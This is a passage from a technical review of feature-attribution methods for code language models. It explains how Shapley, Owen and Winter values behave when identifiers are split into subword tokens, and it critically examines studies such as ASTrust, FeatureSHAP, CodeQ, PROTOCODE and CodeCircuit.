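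*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) used whole words as features. It had models turn building rules into Python scripts, then removed one word of the rule at a time and scored that word by the drop in the script's log probability. Removing the whole word prevents one of its pieces from making up for the loss of another. But if two different words each give the model enough information, both can still score close to zero.

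### Shapley values depend on the number of fragments

Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the features, take such overlaps into account. For feature j, the formula is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j.

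When either of two fragments is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, the one added first gets credit for the whole increase. Each comes first in half the orderings, so each scores 0.5. These scores add up to 1, the same as the score for the whole identifier.

The two scores no longer match once another part of the code also affects the output. Suppose the output changes only when every fragment of a name and one operator in the function's body are all present. In each ordering, the last of these features to be added gets all the credit. A name with k fragments makes k + 1 necessary features, each equally likely to come last, so each gets 1/(k + 1) and the name's fragments add up to k/(k + 1). If the tool treats the name as one feature, there are only two features and each gets 1/2.

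Splitting a name can also lower its score. Suppose the model could work out the answer from either the complete name or the operator. The operator gets the credit unless all k fragments come before it, which happens in 1/(k + 1) of the orderings. The fragments' scores then add up to 1/(k + 1), while the name scored whole again gets 1/2.

| Tokens in the name | Summed score if the model needs both name and operator | Summed score if either is enough | Whole-name score in both cases |
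|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

`addTwoNumbers` is three tokens in Code Llama and four in DeepSeek-Coder, so its summed scores would be 0.75 and 0.8 even if both models needed the name and the operator in the same way. Dividing by the number of tokens wouldn't correct this, because splitting the name raises the sum in one case and lowers it in the other.

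Integrated gradients can have the same problem. If the output is the product of k + 1 inputs and each goes from 0 to 1, every input gets 1/(k + 1), so the total for a name split into k pieces is again k/(k + 1).

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, found a similar effect in credit scoring. A lender can count payments up to three months late and payments more than three months late, or it can count all late payments and those more than three months late. Both methods give the model the same information and lead to the same predictions, but in their example, the Shapley values of the two counts add up to 1/2 with one method and 2/3 with the other. Scoring the two counts as a group gives 1/2 both times. They also prove that summed integrated gradients don't change under this kind of re-encoding, but the proof covers linear transformations that keep the number of features fixed,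 so it doesn't apply when a tokenizer changes how many pieces a name has.

A tool should group all of the code, not just the name being scored, because the name's score depends on how the rest is grouped. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) contrast *groupShapley*, which compares groups with other groups, with earlier work that compares one group with single features. Suppose the output requires both our name and another name of three tokens. If only our name is grouped, it is one of four necessary features and gets 1/4. If both names are grouped, it gets 1/2.

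### When the two approaches agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that summed and group scores are equal if the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each group, and features in different groups are statistically independent. They add that real problems rarely meet these conditions. A code model is very unlikely to meet the first, since attention combines information from different names. The second matters because their method fills in missing features with values that are likely given the rest. For a tool that always uses the same replacement, the first condition is enough.

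*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) attributes the difference to higher-order interactions between a group's features and those outside it. Both approaches split a two-feature interaction in half, so their scores differ only when an interaction involves at least three features. Names split into subwords easily produce such interactions, because the model may need several fragments to recognise a name before combining it with anything else.

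In simulations with ten features, Jullum and colleagues found that the gap grew as features in different groups became more correlated. They also report a large gap for a model with non-linear interactions between pairs of independent features. By their formula there should be no gap in that case, so the one they report may be due to sampling error.

The answer also depends on whether the output is the probability or its logarithm. If each name multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, the log probability is a sum of separate terms, so the two approaches agree exactly for the log probability but generally not for the probability itself. Nobody seems to have measured how large the difference is for identifiers in a real code model.

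### Owen values

Owen values, another idea from game theory, give a score for the whole name and a consistent score for each fragment, so readers can still see the score for `_not` in `is_not_valid`. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the calculation is the same as for Shapley values but uses only orderings that keep each group's members together.

For a name with fragments 1 and 2 and one other feature, 3, four orderings qualify: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Chen and colleagues write out the result for fragment 1:

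Owen(1) = ¼ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ¼ [v(1,2) − v(2)] + ¼ [v(1,3) − v(3)] + ¼ [v(1,2,3) − v(2,3)]

The ordinary Shapley value also includes the orderings 1-3-2 and 2-3-1, where the other feature comes between the fragments. Including them changes the four weights to 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

If the output needs both the name and the operator, the name's total is now 0.5 no matter how the tokenizer splits it. Three fragments get 0.167 each, and four get 0.125 each. Scoring fragments still means running the model on broken names such as `add_umbers`, but this affects only how the credit is divided within the name.

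Scores from methods that follow syntax don't always add up to the total. *SyntaxShap* (2024) tests only combinations of words that fit a sentence's grammatical structure. Its word scores don't add up to the score of the whole sentence, and it can't satisfy two of the four standard conditions for Shapley values.

### Using the syntax tree as the hierarchy

Owen values have one level of groups, but a syntax tree has many. Applying the calculation at each level gives Winter values. The Python library SHAP can already do this with CoalitionExplainer, which accepts any nested hierarchy of features. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* uses it on housing data, but a developer could give it a syntax tree. An older tool, PartitionExplainer, works with hierarchies that split in two at each step. SHAP describes this tool's results as Owen values, though a contributor on GitHub argues that they are Winter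 values.

Following the whole tree has the same drawback as averaging repeatedly up the tree: a name's depth affects its score. Take the earlier example:

```
total = price * quantity + shipping
```

Suppose the output needs all four names and the operators have no effect. At the top of the tree, `total` shares the credit equally with the right-hand side and gets 1/2. `shipping` gets 1/4 at the next level, and `price` and `quantity` get 1/8 each at the level below that. Without the levels above the names, each would get 1/4, which is fairer because the output needs them all equally. Owen values with one group per leaf are therefore better for comparing identifiers. The full tree is more useful for finding the statement that mattered and then looking inside it.

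For long texts, *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) scores whole documents first, then the sentences in the documents that contributed most, and finally the words in the highest-scoring sentences. A similar tool for code could go from functions to statements to identifiers. This would save many model runs, but the tool could miss a statement in which one identifier raises the score and another lowers it, because the statement's total might be too low for the tool to go on to score its identifiers.

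### The number of model runs

Suppose a piece of code has 24 tokens, which form six names of four tokens each. An exact calculation needs this many runs of the model:

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Remove each name in turn | 7 |
| Remove each token in turn | 25 |
| Shapley values for whole names | 64 |
| Owen values for names and their tokens | 2,752 |
| Shapley values for tokens | 16,777,216 |

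The run counts include runs with everything present and, for the last three methods, with everything removed. Shapley values for whole names need 2⁶ = 64 runs, one for each combination of names, while Shapley values for tokens need 2²⁴. Owen values need the same 64 runs as whole names, plus those in which one name is partly present and every other name is fully present or fully absent.

Sampling makes the larger numbers manageable, but the scores are then estimates. Another option is a balanced hierarchy that divides in two at each step, for which SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes the computation as proportional to the square of the number of features. For a real syntax tree, the amount of computation depends on the widest node. A function body with 20 statements has about a million combinations at that level alone. Adding intermediate groups would reduce the number of combinations, but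 those groups wouldn't come from the grammar, and they would influence the scores.

### FeatureSHAP

Vitale and colleagues score whole units in FeatureSHAP, a tool they presented in December 2025. It has three parts:

- The **splitter** divides the input into features. For source code, it uses Tree-sitter to find the function's declaration and top-level statements, and cuts the text where each one starts. For prompts in English, GPT-4.1-mini divides the text, and the tool checks that the pieces add up to exactly the original.
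- The **modifier** deletes features in different combinations.
- The **comparator** measures how similar each new output is to the original. It uses CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow, for code, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, for summaries.

FeatureSHAP treats a loop as one feature no matter how much code it contains, so it doesn't score identifiers. Its scores measure how much each feature helped keep the output similar to the original, not how much it contributed to the original output's probability.

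Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on two tasks, writing Python code from descriptions and summarising Python functions, with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and with GPT-4.1-nano. They inserted an irrelevant feature into each input, kept only the cases where the output did not change, and checked how much credit the feature received. FeatureSHAP gave nonsense sentences an average score of 0.01 to 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for random scoring. They also inserted features from other examples in the same dataset and, as a second baseline, asked GPT-5-mini to assign scores. FeatureSHAP did significantly better than GPT-5-mini in six of the eight combinations of task and model, and the two did not differ significantly in the rest.

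This is a fairly easy test for FeatureSHAP because the filter keeps only inputs where removing the irrelevant feature from the full text has no effect, and FeatureSHAP scores features by the effect of removing them. GPT-5-mini is given no information about how the model responds to a removal. The paper also gives a sampling ratio of 0 but describes exact Shapley values for inputs of up to 12 features, which would need up to 4,096 combinations. If a ratio of 0 means the tool removed only one feature at a time, the low scores follow almost directly from the filter. Vitale and colleagues also acknowledge that a low score for irrelevant text doesn't show that the high scores are right.

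They also surveyed 37 people, about 70% of them PhD or master's students and 19% industry professionals. Each person rated six explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one code-generation example got a median of 3 for faithfulness. The faithfulness question asked whether people agreed that the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important, so it measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. The survey included no token-level explanations for comparison, so it can't show that larger units are better. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others. Another wanted more detailed information, which Owen values could provide.

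For program repair, Vitale and colleagues propose treating the faulty statement or its syntax subtree as one feature and grouping the remaining statements into features of similar size. The tool would replace a feature with code that does the same thing instead of deleting it. This would show whether a repair depends on the faulty code or on unrelated code around it. They also plan to use the syntax tree to keep the code valid when the tool masks part of it.

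### What should replace a removed identifier?

A model can't run on a gap, so every removal method has to choose what it sees instead, and each choice asks a different question. The table shows the options for the parameter `a` in a function that adds two numbers:

| Replacement | Header | Body | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | `def add_numbers(, b):` | `return + b` | What happens if this text is missing? |
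| Mask | `def add_numbers(▢, b):` | `return ▢ + b` | What happens if the model can't read the name? |
| Neutral name in one place | `def add_numbers(x, b):` | `return a + b` | Does this occurrence need to match the others? |
| Consistent renaming | `def add_numbers(x, b):` | `return x + b` | Does the choice of name matter? |

Deleting the name is simplest, but it leaves a header that Python can't parse, and the broken syntax may affect the model's output. A mask keeps the name's place in the code. Enouen and colleagues do something similar by replacing removed tokens with a padding token, which normally fills empty space in the input. Masking works best if the model saw masked tokens in training, as CodeBERT did. A left-to-right model may never have learned what they mean. Using one mask per token reveals how many tokens the name had, so a single mask is better for hiding the name completely.

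Changing the name only in the header leaves `a` undefined in the body. A large change in the output may then be a response to the inconsistency, not evidence that the model relied on the letter `a`. Consistent renaming avoids this problem because the program still does the same thing. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ReCode, as finding that models generate worse code when identifiers are changed, so the choice of name can matter. But a score of zero after consistent renaming doesn't mean that the model made no use of the variable, because it may still have used the fact that the same name appears in the header and the body.

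No replacement name is completely neutral. `x` suggests a number, `tmp` suggests a temporary value, and a random string is so unusual that it may itself affect the output. Averaging over several replacements makes the score less dependent on any one of them. Renaming `add_numbers` to `subtract_numbers` without changing the body tests whether the model follows the name or the code when they disagree.

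A tool could also follow Jullum and colleagues and average over values that are likely given the rest of the input, which for code would mean names that fit the surrounding program. If the program calls `add_numbers` later, the most likely name for the missing function is `add_numbers` itself, and the score will be close to zero. That score correctly measures what the name adds to the rest of the code, but it doesn't show whether the model read the name in the header.

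## What have studies found by reading code models through the syntax tree?

Training on code raises a model's confidence in almost every kind of syntax, and in one family of models it helped more than a sixfold increase in size did. This is the best-supported finding from studies that group token scores by syntax. These studies offer weaker evidence for their other claims, about what causes a model's errors, which parts of the code it relies on, and whether programmers prefer explanations drawn as trees.

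### Confidence in ten kinds of syntax

Palacio and colleagues tested 12 open models, with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on Python code that programmers committed to GitHub between January 2022 and January 2023, after the models' training data ended. The scores measure the models' confidence in this human-written code, combined first by syntax node and then by the ten categories.

They published the scores for ASTxplainer in 2023 and again for ASTrust in 2024. The test data has a different description in each paper: code from repositories with more than 100 stars in one, and from the 200 most popular Python repositories in the other. Yet all 120 category scores agree to two decimal places, so the second paper isn't a replication of the first. The weakest and strongest models scored as follows:

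| Category | GPT-Neo 125M | CodeGen-Mono 2B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data types | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Exceptions | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Scope | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Natural language | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Functional programming | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Operators | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Decisions | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Data structures | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Testing | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
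| Iterations | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Palacio and colleagues suggest that the gap for iterations is small because `for` and `while` mean much the same in English as in code, so a model trained mostly on ordinary text can already predict them. That may be part of the reason, but the category also includes whole `for` statements. In a syntax tree, these include the loop body, so most of their tokens may have nothing to do with looping. The categories also overlap, since a variable name inside a loop affects the scores for both iterations and natural language.

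The natural language category contains comments, strings and identifiers. Palacio and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that models struggle with natural language inside code. In their diagram for the strongest model, however, identifiers score 0.89, strings 0.78 and comments 0.49, so comments were hard to predict but identifiers were not. Grouping the three hid this difference, even though identifiers are the units programmers ask about most.

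Even with a median of 0.89, the model might not have chosen the same names. The last fragments of a name are often easy to predict from the first, and a name is easier to predict once it has appeared. The median over all these tokens can therefore be high even if the model rarely guesses a new name correctly.

### Training data and model size

The CodeGen models allow the cleanest comparison. They come in two sizes, and each version continues the training of the one before it:

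| Training data | 350M, overall | 2B, overall | 350M, iterations | 2B, iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ordinary text | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Then several programming languages | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Then Python alone | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The larger text model scored 0.10 higher overall than the smaller one. Training the smaller model on code raised its score by 0.18. CodeParrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model trained on Python, scored 0.61, almost the same as a text model about 25 times larger. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the kind of training data from the effect of the amount, because the later CodeGen versions were also trained for longer.

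Confidence in iterations fell when training moved from text to several programming languages, and Python training didn't quite restore it. In every other category, both model sizes improved at each step. A single average would have hidden this exception, which is a good reason to look at categories separately. The scores don't show why confidence in iterations fell.

The 2024 paper compares the category scores with one standard measure for each model, which it calls intrinsic performance. The 12 values for this measure are identical to the overall syntax scores in the 2023 paper, so the baseline seems to be an average of the syntax scores themselves. Splitting that average into categories adds detail, but the comparison can't show that the syntax scores capture something an independent measure misses.

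High confidence in human-written code also didn't guarantee that a model's own code would resemble it. When the models completed functions themselves, the model with the highest confidence scores got a CodeBLEU score of 0.181 against the reference code, while CodeParrot-small got 0.194 despite much lower confidence scores. Palacio and colleagues see this as a sign that their method adds information. It is also a reason not to choose a model by its category scores. A model can give high probabilities to each next token of someone else's program and still write a different program when it continues from its own output.

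### Does confidence in a category cause lower error?

Palacio and colleagues also claim that confidence in particular kinds of syntax has a causal effect on a model's overall error. They measure the error as cross-entropy loss, which averages the negative logarithms of the token probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ)

They estimate the effect with a linear regression that controls for the length of the code, the number of nodes and levels in the syntax tree, and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. Identifiers had the largest effect, at −1.78 for the weakest model and −2.89 for the strongest. An effect of −1.78 means an identifier score 0.1 higher goes with a loss about 0.18 lower.

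The problem is that the identifier score and the loss are calculated from the same probabilities. Raising the probabilities of identifier tokens lowers the loss by arithmetic, whatever happens inside the model. The score therefore affects the loss in the same way that a pupil's mathematics mark affects the average of all their marks.

The arithmetic may also explain much of the ranking. Suppose a function has 100 tokens, with 40 in identifiers and two in a `lambda` expression (a short function without a name). If the probability of every identifier token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls by 0.4 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.24. The same rise for the two `lambda` tokens lowers it by only 0.01. More common elements should therefore have larger effects. In the results, closing parentheses had the second-largest effect among the syntax elements, while the effects of `lambda` and list comprehensions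 were close to zero.

Palacio and colleagues checked their estimates with placebo tests, which replace the real scores with unrelated values and repeat the calculation. An unrelated value isn't part of the loss, so its effect should disappear whether the original relationship was causal or merely arithmetic.

A table in the 2023 paper raises another doubt. In both the weakest and the strongest model, cyclomatic complexity has a correlation of 0.58 with the score for `if` statements and 0.32 with the score for `for` statements. Two models with such different confidence would be unlikely to match this closely if the scores measured only confidence. The match would make sense if functions without an `if` had been scored 0, because the score would then mostly record whether a function had an `if`. The 2024 paper describes missing elements as null values, which should prevent this, but it repeats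 the same effects.

The causal result can't support the assumption that the models are well calibrated, although the authors also use it that way. Even a consistently overconfident model would have a lower loss on code to whose actual tokens it assigned higher probability.

### What programmers made of the tree view

In the ASTrust user study, Palacio and colleagues invited 50 people and received 24 valid responses. A control group saw only the code. The others saw the code with one of three displays: the subword tokens in a row with their confidence scores, a partial tree that covered only the generated code, or a complete tree that also covered the prompt. Each person judged four completions generated by GPT-Neo 1.3B.

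| Share of participants who | Token sequence | Partial tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| found the visualisation useful | 57% | 42% | 50% |
| found it easy to read | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| found it unnecessarily complex | 42% | 14% | 67% |
| called the model highly reliable | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| called the model not reliable | 42% | 57% | 67% |

The authors write in their summary that participants viewed the tree displays most favourably, but 57% found the plain sequence useful, compared with 49.8% for the two tree views combined. The partial tree did best on readability and simplicity, and the complete tree did worst on both. It would be fairer to say that people liked a small tree and disliked a large one. This is plausible, because even the shortest example had 47 nodes and the longest had 117.

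The groups were so small that one person could change a result by 14 percentage points or more. The percentages fit groups of seven, seven and six. For example, people in the partial-tree group called the information useful in 39.29% of their answers, which is 11 of 28, or seven people rating four examples each. The complete-tree group's 41.66% is 10 of 24. Together they make 21 of 52, or about 40%, but the paper gives a combined figure of 43.57%, which can't be a weighted average of the two groups because it is higher than both. The 2023 paper reports matching percentages for the visualisations but says there were 40 responses.

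According to the second part of the summary, trees were the most effective display for judging the model's reliability. All four examples contained errors, so calling the model highly reliable was a mistake. Nobody who saw a tree made this mistake, but 29% of those who saw the sequence did, probably two people out of seven. If the display made no difference and two of the 20 participants made the mistake, both would be in the sequence group about 11% of the time.

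The test would also have given a perfect score to a display that made people suspicious of everything. A study of reliability needs to include correct code too, to measure whether people accept good output as well as reject bad output. The paper's table leaves out the control group, so readers can't tell whether any of the displays was better than no display.

In their written comments, participants without scores often blamed the training data, suggesting, for example, that the model hadn't seen enough examples to distinguish `=` from `==`. Participants with scores pointed to low numbers, such as a probability of 0.0096 for an equals sign. The authors count this as insight into the model's decisions, but some participants treated a low score as the reason for the mistake, when it only showed where the model had been unsure.

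### Finding the tokens that are enough for a prediction

CodeQ asks about influence, not confidence. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, look for rationales, the small sets of earlier tokens that are enough for the model to predict the next one. Checking every possible set would take too long, so they use a greedy search:

1. Start with no context tokens.
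2. Try adding each available token, and keep the one that gives the target token the highest probability.
3. Repeat until the model predicts the target.

In one example, the rationale for the keyword `else` includes `if`, a line break, `self` and `context`.

A greedy search won't always find the smallest set. If two tokens are informative only together, neither looks useful alone, so the search may add several others first.

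An ordinary model isn't trained to predict from a few scattered tokens, so its predictions from them would be unreliable. Khati and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on text with tokens randomly removed. For Python, they fine-tuned CodeParrot-small for 60,000 steps, removing tokens at a rate of 50%. They also fine-tuned BART-large, a 400-million-parameter model, to write Java tests.

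The Python experiment used four kinds of prompt, ranging from a docstring alone to a docstring with a function header and part of the body. The model completed 100 prompts of each kind 30 times each, producing 12,000 sequences. The researchers assigned every rationale token to a category, such as loops, punctuation or identifiers, and combined the results.

They chose the greedy search partly to reduce computation. They estimate that KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, needs about 3,048 model runs for a 500-token input, which they consider infeasible for so many sequences. But if the greedy search selects seven of 500 tokens, it tests 500 candidates in the first round, 499 in the second and so on, for a total of about 3,480 runs, which is more than KernelSHAP needs. Each greedy run may still take less computation because it uses only a few tokens of context.

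### Does the model rely on shallow syntax?

Khati and colleagues conclude that the Python model relies on shallow cues, such as indentation and punctuation, far more than on the logic of the program. Their main evidence is how often each category appeared in the rationales. With a function header and a truncated body as the prompt, the average counts per trial included these:

| Category | Times in a rationale | Median probability |
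|---|---|---|
| Errors | 180,000 | 0.063 |
| Expressions | 117,000 | 0.060 |
| Identifiers | 69,300 | 0.065 |
| Structural | 69,100 | 0.064 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |
| Exceptions | 43 | 0.187 |

These counts don't account for how common each category is in code. If a function contains 30 punctuation marks and one `for`, a method that picked tokens at random would choose punctuation 30 times as often. To measure reliance, the study would need to report what share of each category's tokens ended up in rationales.

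The probabilities in the table suggest the opposite, since loops, conditionals and exceptions all have higher medians than punctuation. The median for exceptions is very uncertain because they are so rare, but none of these values suggests that the model ignored program logic when it was available.

The Java experiment shows that frequency and strength can differ widely. A class's fields (the variables that belong to the class) supplied about 11,000 rationale tokens, more than any other part of the input, but their average influence was only 0.006, compared with 0.5 for the method under test.

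The categories make the conclusion hard to check. The largest one, errors, appears to consist of code that the parser couldn't interpret, which is likely when a prompt stops in the middle of a function. The paper's table has no separate row for indentation. The discussion treats the structural and statement categories as evidence of shallow syntax, but the table puts both in the semantic group, alongside loops and conditionals. Moving these two categories to the other group would change the conclusion, even though the rationales would stay the same.

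The paper also describes the model as adapting its reasoning to the prompt. For example, the link from assertions to exceptions was 0.490 when the prompt contained only a docstring, but zero when it contained the header and truncated body. Both categories are rare, though, and the number of exception tokens varied between trials by more than its average, so a few unusual completions could produce a large change. The pattern may be real, but testing it would require uncertainty estimates for the individual links.

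### The fall in entropy

Khati and colleagues use Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to argue that their categories reveal real structure. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The paper reports the following entropies before and after grouping:

| Prompt | Tokens | Categories | Change |
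|---|---|---|---|
| Header and truncated body | 18.18 | 9.74 | −46.4% |
| Docstring, header and body | 20.83 | 9.95 | −52.2% |
| Docstring and header | 20.89 | 9.98 | −52.2% |
| Docstring only | 19.82 | 9.93 | −49.9% |

The abstract describes this as a reduction of more than 50%, which is true for two of the four prompts. The larger problem is that grouping can never increase entropy. If X is the token and g(X) is its category, then

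H(X) = H(g(X)) + H(X | g(X))

The last term is the uncertainty about which token it is once the category is known, and it can't be negative. Even meaningless groups reduce entropy. For example, eight equally likely tokens have an entropy of 3 bits, and putting them at random into two groups of four lowers it to 1 bit, a 67% reduction.

The paper doesn't compare its categories with random ones. Comparing entropy alone wouldn't help, because the entropy of a grouping depends only on how often each group occurs, so random groups with the same frequencies would have the same entropy. A better test would check whether the real categories predict something that random groups don't, such as which rationale tokens the model will need for a new program.

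The entropy values are also hard to explain. The paper's table lists 30 categories, which can have an entropy of at most 4.9 bits. Using the counts in that table, the entropy for the first prompt should be about 3 bits, not 9.74. A token entropy of 20.89 bits would need at least 1.9 million different outcomes, far more than a normal vocabulary contains. So the calculation can't have simply compared vocabulary entries with the 30 listed categories. It may have treated combinations of tokens, or the same token in different positions, as separate outcomes.

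A second claim is that grouping makes the signal about six times stronger, because the median probability rises from below 0.012 for tokens to between 0.06 and 0.07 for most categories. But a median doesn't add up weak signals as a sum does. If nearly every token belongs to a category with a median near 0.06, about half of all tokens must score at least that much, and the median over tokens can't be 0.012. The two figures must therefore summarise different sets of values. The lower one may include many pairs of concepts with no influence on each other.

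### Are the rationales "faithful by design"?

Khati and colleagues call their rationales faithful by design because the selected tokens are enough for the model to make its prediction. This is an advantage over attention weights, which guarantee nothing about the output. But the guarantee applies to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning with half the context missing may have trained that model to use whatever tokens remain, while the original model may depend on one particular token. The rationale therefore explains the original model only if fine-tuning left its behaviour largely unchanged.

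This would matter in the VS Code extension that the authors propose, which would warn developers when a variable's name heavily influenced the generated code. If the editor used an ordinary code model to write code and a fine-tuned copy to explain it, the warning could be true of the copy but not of the model that wrote the code.

Tokens can also be enough for a prediction without being the reason for it. For example, `if` and the indentation might each be enough to predict `else`. The search may then choose `if` and stop, even though the model relies mainly on indentation when it has the full context. Deletion tests on the full input can help reveal such cases.

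The study then compared the rationales with the judgement of 37 people (15 researchers and 22 students). They saw five Python completions and five Java tests, eight of the ten containing errors, and named the tokens they thought were responsible for selected parts of the output. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens found in both the rationales and the people's selections by the number found in either. It was 0.306 for Java and 0.074 for Python, where about one token was shared for every 13 or 14 found in either.

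Khati and colleagues interpret this as a gap between human and machine reasoning, but part of the gap may come from the measure. If a rationale has seven tokens and a person names only three, the score can't exceed 3/7, or 0.43. If the comparison used subword tokens, someone who named a whole identifier would also lose points whenever the rationale contained only one of its fragments. The paper doesn't report how well the participants agreed with one another, so it's hard to tell how low 0.074 is. People may choose very different tokens even when they understand a program in the same way.

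After seeing CodeQ's rationales, 53.6% of participants agreed with those for Python and 62% with those for Java. So people often accepted an explanation that had little in common with their own. They may have recognised clues they had overlooked, or the explanation may just have looked reasonable. Their agreement is evidence that the rationales are plausible. The low overlap is not evidence that the rationales are wrong, since people can also be mistaken about what a model uses.

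In the same survey, 78% of participants found the syntax-based explanations informative, but only 52% found them easy to read. The study had no token-level display for comparison, although some participants said that token-level methods were too detailed.

### The influence of examples in a prompt

In *PROTOCODE*, Bodla and Yang (2025) automatically select worked examples for a code model's prompt, then try to measure which parts of the generated code the examples influenced most. The study covers six models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It averages token scores over syntax nodes, as ASTrust does, and reports them in eight categories.

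To get a token's score, they represent the examples by a vector a and the token by a vector w. They calculate the dot product a · w, which is larger when the vectors point in similar directions, and take its gradient with respect to w:

∂(a · w) / ∂w = a

The gradient doesn't contain w, so if a is (2, 1), the gradient is (2, 1) for every token in the output, whether it is a bracket or a variable name. As written, the formula gives all tokens in a program the same score, so no syntax category can score higher than another. The published charts show differences between categories, so either the software did something else or a later step, such as normalisation, produced the differences. Until that is clear, we can't tell from the charts which code the examples influenced.

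Bodla and Yang also interpret their scores as a measure of ability, although the scores are supposed to measure the influence of the examples. Exception handling had the lowest scores, so they conclude that the models are less dependable when writing it. But a model that already wrote exception handling perfectly might get a low score because the examples didn't influence it. Calling the scores "confidence" makes this mistake easier to miss.

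The examples improved the code slightly. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, CodeLlama 7B solved 3.0% at the first attempt with the selected examples and 2.1% without any. This shows that examples can affect the output as a whole, but it doesn't show which syntax they affected.

Their main objection to ASTrust is that it must store a probability for every vocabulary entry at every step, which would take a lot of memory. This overstates the memory needed. The model computes all those probabilities, but a tool can save only the one for the chosen token.

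### Judging code one line at a time

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of the model's internal computation for each line of code, rather than each syntax node, and tests whether the graph's shape can reveal errors. It doesn't add up token scores.

To build the graph, the researchers replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, networks that express the same computation through a small number of active features. The graph's nodes are these features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and extra nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Each edge shows how much one node contributed to another. After removing weak connections, they describe each graph with numbers such as its size, density and how much of the flow passes through a few central nodes. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the line is correct.

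The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on Python problems from MBPP and on Java and C++ versions of them. He and colleagues report that the graphs predicted correctness better than methods based on the model's output probabilities, and that changing selected nodes could correct faulty code. The second result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the computation and observing a different result.

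Individual graph measures only partly separate correct from incorrect lines. The average number of active features differs between the two groups by about half a standard deviation. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, someone using only this measure could pick out the incorrect line from a random pair of one correct and one incorrect line about 64% of the time. The classifier can do better because it combines many measures. Some of these measures may also reflect a line's length or difficulty, and longer lines have more opportunities for errors.

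The labels came from GPT-4o, not from running the code, so the classifier learned to predict GPT-4o's judgement. Even a programmer can find it difficult to decide which line is wrong. If a loop stops one step too early, the mistake could be in the loop's condition or in the line that set its limit, and changing either would fix the program. Tests would show that the program fails, but not which line to label.

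The graphs also hold the model's attention fixed, so they can show what happened to information after attention moved it, but not why attention connected particular positions. This matters for identifiers because attention carries the first fragments of a split name to the last one. A graph could therefore show that the complete name affected a line without showing how the model assembled that name.

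### Small models

The largest model in these experiments has 7 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 3 billion. The methods are better suited to small, open models. ASTrust needs token probabilities, so Palacio and colleagues left out GPT-4 because OpenAI's API restricted access to those probabilities. CodeQ requires fine-tuning the model before explaining it, and CodeCircuit needs transcoders trained for that model.

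The confidence results may change most as models improve. Category scores range from 0.32 to 0.74 in the weakest model and from 0.73 to 0.94 in the strongest. If this trend continues, the categories will differ too little to be useful, and it will make more sense to look for the few tokens that models still predict with low confidence. Repeating the test would also require newer code, because the 2022 commits that were new to these models may well be in the training data of current ones.

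## Does merging token scores make an explanation more faithful?

Merging token scores sometimes makes an explanation more faithful. It helps most when the model relies on a whole name and the scores of the name's fragments are noisy, but it makes the explanation less faithful when one fragment has most of the influence. In the closest experiments on code models, edits that followed the syntax tree identified influential variables more precisely than edits that ignored it. However, those experiments used old models and compared grammar tokens with larger pieces of syntax, not subword tokens with identifiers.

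### Testing an explanation by removing code

The usual way to test attribution scores is to remove the parts of the input that scored highest and run the model again. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, describes two widely used measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In their common form, they are

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

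Here x is the code, y is the model's original output and r is the set of top-ranked units. Suppose the model gives y a probability of 0.90. If removing the top-ranked units lowers that probability to 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.70. If keeping only those units gives a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

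An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a model can produce the same answer from either a function's name or its body, keeping only the name preserves the output, but removing the name barely changes it.

These tests apply only to attribution scores, because a confidence score doesn't predict what will happen if we remove a token.

### Comparing equal amounts of code

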